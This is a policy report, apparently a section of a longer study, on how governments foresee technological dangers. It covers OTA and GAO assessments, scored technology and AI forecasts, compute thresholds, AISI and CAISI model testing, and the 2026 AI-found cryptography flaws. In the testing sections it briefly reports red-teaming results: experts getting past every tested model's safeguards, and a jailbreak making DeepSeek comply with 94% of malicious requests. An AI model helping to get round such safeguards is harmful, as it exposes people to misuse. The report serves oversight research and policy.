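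GAO published the study on 20 November, nine months after the first of these incidents and five months after the second. Commerce Department officials had to decide without the finished study when they restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in June. *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity Technology Assessment*, an entry in the project database of the European network of parliamentary assessment offices (EPTA), gives May 2026 as the study's start date. But the study was already on the list that Brown gave the Senate in mid-April, so it took at least seven months. That is much faster than OTA's usual one to two years, but slow for a field in which the first incident happened before the study's official start.

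The National Academies tried a format meant to be quicker. *Implications of Recent Advancements in Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026) is a "rapid expert consultation" on the same subject, and its three authors alone are responsible for the content. An assessment that involves many experts and several reviews is unlikely to be as fast as one by three people, though it may contain fewer mistakes.

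GAO took its two examples of attacks from industry reporting. It also held a meeting of experts from government, industry and universities, and reviewed documents and research. These methods are good for explaining a danger that security companies have already found, but less likely to uncover one that no company has noticed or chosen to publish. The experts said too little data was being shared, and GAO found no widely accepted criteria for measuring how well generative AI can attack or defend computer systems.

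The study offers 16 policy options, such as requiring human approval before an AI security tool takes a consequential action. None specifies which models are dangerous enough to restrict. GAO's assessments are supposed to leave such choices to lawmakers, as OTA's were.

Judging OTA's predictions properly would require a much larger sample. The office put more than 100,000 pages of its work on CD-ROM when it closed, so a researcher could extract the predictions and check them against later events, as Simpson and colleagues did for medical technologies. Omissions would be harder to interpret. If OTA never studied a technology that later proved dangerous, the staff may have failed to see the danger, or they may have seen it and waited for a committee to request a study.

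### Another attempt in 2026

On 29 October 2026, four Democrats and one Republican in the House introduced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology. The office would have to report on emerging trends "of national importance" and answer lawmakers' questions within two weeks (Will, 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*). Its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave for up to a year from universities, research groups or industry.

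The sponsors want several things from the office, as their predecessors did. In U.S. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), a joint announcement, Mark Takano says that Congress is "flying blind into the future", while Sean Casten asks how many revolutionary technologies Congress has failed to fund. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor, wants laws that do not unnecessarily hinder innovation. An office could help with all of these, but warning about a dangerous technology and advising on which technologies to fund are different work, and may please different members.

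The two-week rule addresses the old complaint about slowness and could give more members a reason to use the office. It could also cause a stronger version of OTA's drift, because staff with a legal deadline for every question will find it hard to make time for subjects nobody has asked about. Visiting experts could stay for only one year, and OTA's full assessments took one to two years, so many visitors would leave before a similar study was finished. Experts on leave from industry would bring current knowledge, but they might expect to return to companies affected by their work.

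The bill to revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) specifies no funding. The most recent request for a revived office was $6 million, less than a fifth of OTA's final annual budget after adjusting for inflation. Earlier bills to bring back the office failed, and this one had about two months left before the congressional session ended.

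## Scored forecasts: how well experts foresee technologies

Nobody has scored the predictions in the Pentagon's lists or OTA's reports, but researchers have checked other technology forecasts against what happened. Between 14% and 89% of those forecasts were right, depending on the study and the measure. Much of that spread probably comes from differences in scoring rules. Predicting that a technology will exist by some distant deadline is far easier than predicting the year it will arrive, and officials who want to act in time need to know the approximate year.

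### Military technologies, 20 to 30 years ahead

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assesses 81 forecasts that American writers made in the 1990s about how armies would fight in 2020. The forecasts came from five sources: a novel, a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book and an Army study. A forecast counted as entirely true if, in any technologically developed country, a working system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. Ten senior civilian scientists from the US Army each scored the forecasts alone, from 0 to 1, and could skip subjects outside their expertise. Where the scores differed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave extra weight to specialists.

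The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti also found that 89% of the forecasts concerned areas where research was still active and had advanced significantly. That measure is lenient, because research on a weapon can advance for decades without producing one that works.

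An older set of forecasts shows a similar gap between information technology and other fields. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright had a panel of technologists and futurists rate 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. The panel judged fewer than half of the predictions good and timely, but it judged about 80% of those in computers and communications correct. Albright's explanation was that computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow.

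A score of 0.76 is respectable for forecasts made more than 20 years ahead. Kott and Perconti scored the forecasts about two years before the deadline, so a few more may have come true since. But some of their choices limit what a regulator can learn from the result. They left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, along with anything too sensitive to judge from public information, and so excluded many of the dangers that control lists exist for. They deleted caveats, so a writer who had called a weapon merely possible got full credit if it appeared. They also counted forecasts that failed but not technologies that appeared without anyone forecasting them, an omission they considered serious.

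Some forecasts on the list also contradict each other. Two sources expected combat aircraft with lasers powerful enough to destroy other aircraft, while another said that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms. Two more disagreed in the same way about electromagnetic guns. A contradictory pair will usually average about 0.5 whatever happens. These pairs account for four of the nine statements on line-of-sight weapons, the category with the lowest average score, 0.50. An official who read all five sources in 2000 would have found both answers for each weapon and no way to choose between them.

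### Getting the year right

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues used a stricter rule in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). They evaluated forecasts that gave a year for a particular event, and excluded those more than 20 years ahead as outliers. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time horizon on either side of the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 would succeed if the event happened between 2007 and 2013.

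By this rule, about 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for eleven years or more did, even though the longer forecasts were allowed a wider margin of error. Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes, and only the time horizon and the forecasting method made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Carie Mullins, one of the four researchers, had also carried out a study for the Pentagon on past forecasts in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), that study found trend-based methods better at predicting timing than expert opinion, which is what advisory committees mainly offer.

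Japan has an unusually long official record of forecasts. Since 1971 it has polled experts every five years by the Delphi method, in which respondents see a summary of everyone's answers and can then revise their own. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes a follow-up of the first five surveys, which covered 4,320 topics. Each survey drew between about 1,300 and 2,500 responses. Twelve expert panels rated the topics as fully, partly or not realised, and judged about 70% to be at least partly realised.

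Much of that figure comes from topics that were only partly realised. In its *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), the Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research centre, breaks down the results of each survey about 20 years on. In the first survey, 28% of topics were fully realised and 36% partly; in the fifth, 10% were fully realised and 58% partly. The institute's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) outlines a more careful procedure, used in a later follow-up of the 1990s surveys. Researchers looked for published evidence that a technology existed, and polled experts only when the researchers could not assess a topic objectively.

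The panels in the earlier follow-up did not check the predicted years, because it was sometimes hard to say exactly when a technology had arrived. One of Yokoo's examples shows how large an error this can hide. In Japan's sixth survey, in 1997, experts predicted that scientists would be able to clone livestock from body cells in 2015. Just after they replied, researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. Such a topic counts as realised under the follow-up's rule, but under the rule that Fye and colleagues used, the cloning would have had to happen between about 2010 and 2020, so the forecast failed by more than twelve years.

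Yokoo blames the survey's use of the median answer, which can hide the views of a minority who turn out to be right. Experts also erred in the other direction. They predicted a way to prevent cancer from spreading through the body, and each new survey gave a later date for it.

### Rewriting a forecast as a rule

One of the forecasts in Kott and Perconti's list reads: "A robotic (unmanned?) ground vehicle will be used as a scout". Seven of its nine assessors gave it full marks, and the other two gave it 0.7 and 0.3. It would have been a good guide for an Army research manager, but a customs officer could not have applied it, because a remote-controlled toy with a camera can scout too. A usable control-list entry might look like this, with invented numbers:

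> Unmanned ground vehicles able to travel 20 kilometres or more over unprepared terrain without a human steering them, at an average speed of 15 kilometres per hour or more, and carrying sensors able to detect a person at 1 kilometre.

Someone writing this in the 1990s would have needed to choose suitable figures for range, speed and detection distance, and to realise that driving without a human was the feature that mattered. If the writer had an independent 80% chance of getting each of these four things right, the chance of getting them all right would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The original forecast averaged 0.89, so making it precise enough for a licence officer would have reduced its accuracy by more than half.

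This creates a selection problem for anyone who relies on scored forecasts. Kott and Perconti had to discard statements that were too vague to assess, such as one about the "growing role of information". But the statements they kept could still be vague about speed, range and cost, which a legal definition depends on. The broad fields in BIS's 2018 call for comments would also do well on a lenient test, since natural language processing and quantum computing have advanced a great deal since.

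### AI capabilities that arrived early

Kott and Perconti gave a forecast full marks if the technology appeared by 2020, even if it arrived 15 years early. A research manager might not mind this, but for a regulator, expecting a technology too late is more dangerous than expecting it too early. When forecasters have been wrong about AI, they have mostly expected advances too late.

The clearest case is a survey about virology. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They asked when a language model would match a top-performing team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Most participants expected this after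 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

Part of the forecasters' mistake was about what AI models could already do. SecureBio reports in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that models had begun to surpass experts a year before it tested them. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8%, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. The forecasters had no measurements of these abilities, so earlier testing might have helped them more than greater foresight.

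Other researchers have scored AI forecasts on a wider range of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters, and published early results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers forecasts by 421 volunteers, mostly junior people in AI who expected rapid progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts by several groups with events up to October 2026. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the result of a laboratory trial.

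| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI match a top virology team on the troubleshooting test? | After 2030 | By April 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Will AI reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Yes, in July 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| When will AI solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem? | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 | Todd |
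| How many cybersecurity competition tasks will AI solve by the end of 2025? | 62% | 82% | Epoch AI |
| Will OpenAI raise its rating of biological, chemical and similar risks to "high" in 2025? | 30% chance | Yes | Epoch AI |
| How many real software problems will AI fix on a standard test by the end of 2025? | 88% | 80.9% | Epoch AI |
| How many novices with AI help will complete three laboratory tasks? | 27% | 5.2% | Parry and colleagues |

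Epoch AI's volunteers expected the best model to score 40% on a difficult mathematics test, and it scored 40.7%. Their forecasts were less accurate for cyberattack skills and biological risk, which matter more to a regulator. Many had assumed that AI companies would be reluctant to report high cybersecurity scores. The biological question also depended on OpenAI's judgement of its own models, so respondents had to predict the company's behaviour as well as the technology.

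In the laboratory trial, the forecasters expected too much of AI. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use language models from mid-2025. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all three tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

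Forecasters had therefore underestimated how well models would answer questions about laboratory work, and overestimated how much those answers would help a beginner do that work. Participants in the 2022 tournament were similarly too pessimistic about AI test scores and too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Physical work may be harder to speed up. But the laboratory result applies to models that are now more than a year old.

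Some forecasters have also expected AI to move faster than it did. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described very rapid progress over the following three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised this to about 75% in July. By November, new estimates of how much AI was speeding up its own development were higher than they had expected. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. In August, the highest chance any of them gave it of arriving before 2029 was 50%.

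### Whether the forecaster's job mattered

The surveys do not show that industry experts predict less danger than academics do, even though industry experts' employers would bear the cost of any controls. Since mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has polled a large panel on AI every month, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people who work in industry. *Introducing LEAP* compared these groups two at a time and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would have produced about 20. This is only limited reassurance about official advice, because a survey answer costs a company nothing, while a comment to BIS may lead to a licence requirement.

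Subject experts and generalists made different forecasts, but neither group was consistently more accurate. On four AI questions in the 2022 tournament, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, while superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Yet the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions scored so far. In the laboratory study, superforecasters expected 16% of the AI group to succeed and virologists expected 40%. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, were furthest from the result, but that ranking is tentative because only 17 of them took part.

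The heads of AI companies have a better recent record than either group, according to Todd. They were usually a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. Todd, who was also on the institute's panel, expected faster progress than most of its members but still predicted that AI would reach only 32% on the mathematics test by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

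This is awkward for a regulator that wants to rely less on companies. Company leaders can see unreleased models, which may explain some of their accuracy, but they also have reason to impress investors. Predicting that a model will be powerful helps them raise money, but warning that it will be dangerous may bring regulation. Todd's comparison mostly covers forecasts of capability, so it can't show whether company leaders would be equally reliable about danger.

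### Looking five to ten years ahead

BIS has expected its own advisory committee to look five to ten years ahead. If such a committee predicted that ten technologies would arrive in eight years, and did as well as the forecasters that Fye and colleagues scored, about four of the ten would arrive within two and a half years of the predicted date, but the committee would not know in advance which four.

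For AI, eight years may be far too long. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Most of the improvement the panel expected by the end of the year appeared in published results in under three weeks.

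A committee could improve its forecasts by starting from trends. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat the formula. However, identifying a trend requires a series of measurements, and a dangerous capability may have none until someone designs a test. Trends can also change, as they did when AI progress accelerated after 2024. Todd's early forecasts underestimated progress partly because it was unclear whether the faster pace would last.

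Some forecasters reply that dates matter less than this suggests. A National Academies chapter on technology forecasting argues that a forecast can succeed without being accurate. In *Better Forecasts*, Vanston judges forecasts by whether they improve decisions. A government can prepare for a capability without knowing when it will arrive, much as a city can adopt a building code without predicting the next earthquake.

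The biosecurity study shows how this could work. Its median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but only to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A committee could recommend the screening based on these estimates, even if its members disagreed by ten years about when AI would have that ability.

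Preparing this way also makes precise rules easier to write. A legal limit has to describe what would be dangerous, and engineers can sometimes work out the dangerous level of performance long before anyone can build a device that reaches it. The Pentagon's working groups did this for deformable mirrors by specifying a critical speed, and they didn't need to predict exactly when such mirrors would arrive. An AI rule could similarly take effect when a model passed a specified test.

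Choosing the right test is difficult. A rule tied to the virology test would have taken effect by April 2025, yet Active Site's trial found that models from that summer gave novices no significant help with the laboratory tasks. Officials might still have wanted the rule as a precaution, particularly since an expert could benefit from advice that a novice can't use. But they would have been acting on a test score that did not translate into practical ability for the trial's participants.

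The conditional estimates are also uncertain. Researchers can score a prediction that a model will pass a test, but they cannot easily check how much a capability would raise the risk of an epidemic that has not happened. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but treats conditional questions as an unsolved problem. A committee also cannot simply trust its most accurate members on long-term dangers, because in the 2022 tournament people's accuracy on short-term questions did not correlate with their views on the largest risks.

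Preparation also depends on people thinking of the danger in advance and noticing when it arrives. A rule that takes effect when a model passes a test does nothing until someone runs the test. In virology, the test showing that models had surpassed experts came about a year after the first models did so.

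## Testing: what government laboratories learn about AI models, and when

Testing avoids the hardest part of forecasting because the model already exists. Officials can put virologists' questions to a finished model before the public gets it, and restrict the model or warn people if it does too well. They do not have to guess the year in which AI will match a team of virologists, but someone still has to pick the right models, get access to them in time and think of the right questions.

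### Picking models by the size of their training

A thorough evaluation takes skilled people weeks, so governments need a quick way to decide which models to evaluate. They have mostly used compute thresholds. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told developers to report any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, along with the results of their own safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce any serious risks.

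A developer can estimate the total before training starts. For an ordinary language model it is roughly

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

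6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵.

That is nearly four times the European limit but less than half the American one. Both limits are round numbers near or above the size of the largest training runs of their day, and nobody had measured a danger that begins at either one.

The thresholds also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If, for illustration, the amount needed halved every year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2026 and fall below the European limit in 2027. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which gives it some of the large model's abilities without most of the computation.

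A model can solve problems after training that it could not solve in a single quick answer, either by working on them at length or by dividing them among many copies. This takes very little computation compared with training. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so if a thousand copies of the Llama model each wrote 10 million tokens, they would use about 8 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.02% of what the training took. A legal limit on training computation would apply equally whether one copy ran or a thousand.

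Even so, a compute threshold is a reasonable first filter. A developer knows how much compute it will use when it plans the training, but can test the model only once it exists. Outsiders can roughly check the amount from the number of chips and how long they ran. The threshold spares university laboratories and small companies, and publishing it gives attackers no useful information. It works badly as the only filter, because it would miss a capable model just below the threshold. To address this, the AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold on other grounds. It also lets a developer above the threshold argue against its model's inclusion.

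### The American switch to a secret benchmark

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his administration's first day, according to a note by the law firm Lewis Brisbois on what replaced it. The number 10²⁶ remains in California's reporting law, but the Commerce Department's control on model weights, which also used it, is gone. In Europe, the Act allowed the Commission to start enforcing the duties on large models in August 2026.

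The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, has the director of the National Security Agency decide which AI models count as "covered frontier models". The director, whose agency breaks foreign codes and protects classified American systems, uses a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners.

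Officials had considered a longer period. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House withdrew that draft when technology executives had already gathered for the signing. The signed order also bars interpreting the review as a licence requirement. The Commerce Department still had a compulsory power under export law, and used it the same month against two Anthropic models.

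Unlike a compute threshold, a capability benchmark can identify a small, efficient model. But this one covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that gave excellent advice on growing viruses but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The threshold is also secret, so a developer has to ask the government whether a model is covered, and nobody outside can judge whether the threshold is sensible.

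The rest of the arrangement is nearly as private. A White House official told Axios that the framework for these reviews was finished by the August deadline but would not describe its contents (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of companies were present when officials presented it, and that smaller developers were unhappy about this. Hiding the test questions makes sense, since a developer could train a model on them. It is harder to see why the confidentiality rules or the names of the trusted partners need the same protection.

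### The British institute

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. No law requires companies to show it their models, so it depends on their agreement, but it is well connected. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director.

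In a typical cyber evaluation, testers give the model a practice computer system with a known weakness and a piece of text hidden behind it. If the model retrieves the text, it has found and used the weakness. They set tasks of increasing difficulty and compare the results with how long a human expert would need. In biology, they compare a model's answers with those of people with doctorates, or check whether novices write better laboratory plans with the model's help.

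UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that for two years the institute shared its results mainly within government and with the companies. In December 2025 the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, drawn from tests of more than 30 models. Models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time in 2025, up from about a tenth of the time in early 2024. One model tested in 2025 was the first to complete tasks that normally require more than ten years of experience. The length of cyber tasks that models could finish without help was doubling roughly every eight months.

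The testers also found ways past the safeguards of every system they examined, although this was getting harder. An expert needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. These figures are a year old and are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, but forecasters need regular measurements like these to extend a trend.

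The report presents totals and trends, as techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) notes, and mostly does not name the models behind them. Companies may cooperate more readily on those terms, but the public cannot tell when British officials first learned of a particular ability, or whether they told the developer or the developer told them. That makes it harder to judge the institute as an early-warning body.

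### The American centre

The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The center began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's main point of contact in the government. In 2026 "Super Intelligence" replaced "AI" in the name, but most people still know the center as CAISI.

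CAISI's access to models also rests on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024 and have since renegotiated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. NIST's announcement of those deals, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports more than 40 evaluations so far, some on advanced models that developers had not yet released.

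Developers often give the centre versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This is important for capability tests because an ordinary version may refuse to answer a question about a toxin. The tester then learns that the refusal works but not whether the model knows the answer, and somebody may later find a way round the refusal. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can use questions too sensitive to show to a company's staff.

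CAISI's official duties can conflict. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists evaluating risks from cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons, as well as representing the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. An office can do both honestly, but a finding that an American model is dangerous would help the foreign regulators the office is supposed to resist.

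CAISI's position in Washington weakened in 2026. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), sent in June, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the White House had reined in the unit. Under the June order, the NSA decides which models are covered, and NIST takes part only through the Commerce Secretary, whom the drafters added to the list of people to consult. CAISI still leads the unclassified evaluations. Giving the NSA this role makes sense for cyber risks, because the agency has more experience of keeping secrets and breaking into computers, but it makes less sense for biology. It also moves the results further from public view.

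Money is the other constraint. NIST describes CAISI's teams as small. The most quoted budget figure is the $55 million in Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, but that appears to cover all of NIST's work on measuring AI, of which the centre is one part. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that a centre able to handle the most serious risks would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to raise the centre's direct funding and create a foundation that could help NIST recruit. It also suggests that the Commerce Department could move existing money without waiting for Congress.

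### Published models and unreleased ones

A government can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission, because the developer has published the weights. It can download the model, run it on its own computers for as long as it likes and publish the results. This is why so many of CAISI's public results concern Chinese models. In September 2025 the centre reported that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. In 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro (in April) and GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June.

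The weakness of this kind of testing is its timing. Everyone else can download the model on the same day as the government laboratory, and no government can recall the copies. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, according to NIST, about two months after the previous version. If an assessment takes several weeks, its readers may already be using a newer model.

Safeguards inside a published model may not last either. In October 2026 UK AISI reported on protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The filtering worked and largely preserved the models' other abilities, but further training could sometimes undo its effect. The same day, the institute published a study of whether coding agents can rebuild a biological AI tool from a scientific paper. If they can reliably, restricting access to the tool will achieve less.

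Before a model is released, a warning could still change what happens, but the government can examine the model only if the developer agrees or a law requires it. In the United States and Britain, access depends mainly on the developer's agreement, so the developer can influence which version the testers get, how long they have it and what they may publish. Testers who want to see the next model also have a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Testing makes regulators less dependent on companies' claims about their products, but they still depend on what companies choose to show them.

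Early access can also give governments time to prepare. The British trends report put the best open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap still holds, a government that finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased American model can expect the same ability in a freely available one within a year. The government cannot stop that model from appearing, but it would have some months to fix software, screen DNA orders or replace weak encryption.

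### Who found the recent jumps

The most useful way to check the laboratories is to look at cases in which AI abilities rose sharply and see who noticed. The table lists one case from each of the fields that worry officials most.

| Ability | Who found it | When the US government knew | Time before public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level help with virology experiments | SecureBio, an outside organisation, in results from April 2025 | By publication at the latest | None; earlier public models had already passed experts |
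| "Critical" cyber ability in OpenAI's Astra | OpenAI, which announced it on 1 September 2026 | By the announcement at the latest | Short; OpenAI said broad release would follow soon |
| Weaknesses in widely used cryptography | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately, in 2026 | "Promptly" after discovery; exact dates secret | Unknown; the models were unreleased during testing |

No government laboratory is publicly known to have made any of these discoveries first. On the public record, companies were first in cyber and cryptography, and an independent group was first in biology. CAISI or UK AISI may have noticed one of these things earlier without publishing it, since most of their results stay private.

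The Astra case went fairly well for a voluntary system. OpenAI's safety rules include a "critical" level for cyber ability, and the company said the model had reached it before broad release. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to limit the most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first. But the company wrote the threshold, ran the test and chose the remedy itself, shortly before it hoped to sell shares to the public.

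An earlier discovery had already changed government policy. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, it reported that the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities without human help. Cooper and colleagues link the June executive order to reports of this kind. The US government had been testing models for almost two years by then, and CAISI may well have contributed to the case for the order, but the public alarm came from Anthropic's announcement.

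### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

Most secure connections on the internet rely on public-key cryptography, mainly RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Each depends on a mathematical problem that is easy to set and extremely hard to solve. A large quantum computer could solve both problems, so NIST has published "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics, and organisations have been slowly moving to them.

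The first public sign that AI might matter here came in July, when Anthropic published its findings. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers developed with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. The other improves on known attacks against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Anthropic could publish both because neither affected any system in use.

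On 2 December the NSA, the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made a more serious disclosure. They said American AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA issued its own notice to operators of classified and military systems (NSA, 2026). It described the discoveries, together with quantum computing, as a "significant threat" and urged operators to speed up the move to post-quantum methods at once.

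The two messages are compatible, because a weakness that is harmless this month can still justify replacing equipment if the work takes years. But readers found them confusing. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that specialists stressed there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, while advising businesses to move quickly anyway. British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed and also saw no immediate threat, according to a Register report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

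The joint statement that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published on 5 December supplied some of the missing history. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the flaws "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there, but they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies reported them to the government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

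This makes it impossible to work out how much warning the government had. "Promptly" could mean a day or several weeks. The companies have not identified the models either, so outsiders cannot compare the date of discovery with a date of release. The warning clearly came before any public account of the attacks, and that interval matters more to people who run computer systems.

In the announcement, officials took the unusual step of telling people what to do without telling them exactly what was wrong. This avoids much of the difficulty that kept governments silent about the Novichok agents, because an attacker learns that a weakness exists but gets no description of it. Officials could do this only because a replacement already existed, and most biological dangers have no equivalent of a post-quantum standard.

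Some details became public, and people soon began guessing at the rest. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance told operators to remove several methods, including some that websites use widely. The programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the list that there was an attack on common elliptic curves that would work on an ordinary computer. The head of Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that one standard curve, P-256, was "broken", a word that cryptographers also use when an attack is too slow to be practical.

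In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) criticises NIST for adding little to this. NIST's statement of 3 December named no algorithms and did not appear to address the private findings. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will replace their encryption without enough testing and break important systems. A vague warning could therefore harm people who had no part in the decision to keep the details secret. But a full description could have let criminals or foreign agencies use the attack before anyone had replaced their encryption.

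Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew. The agency employs many mathematicians and has reason to keep a weakness secret if it can use it to read foreign messages. There is no public evidence that it knew. If it did, the government had chosen not to disclose what it knew, and the companies' discovery would have forced it to act. Only people with access to classified files can settle this.

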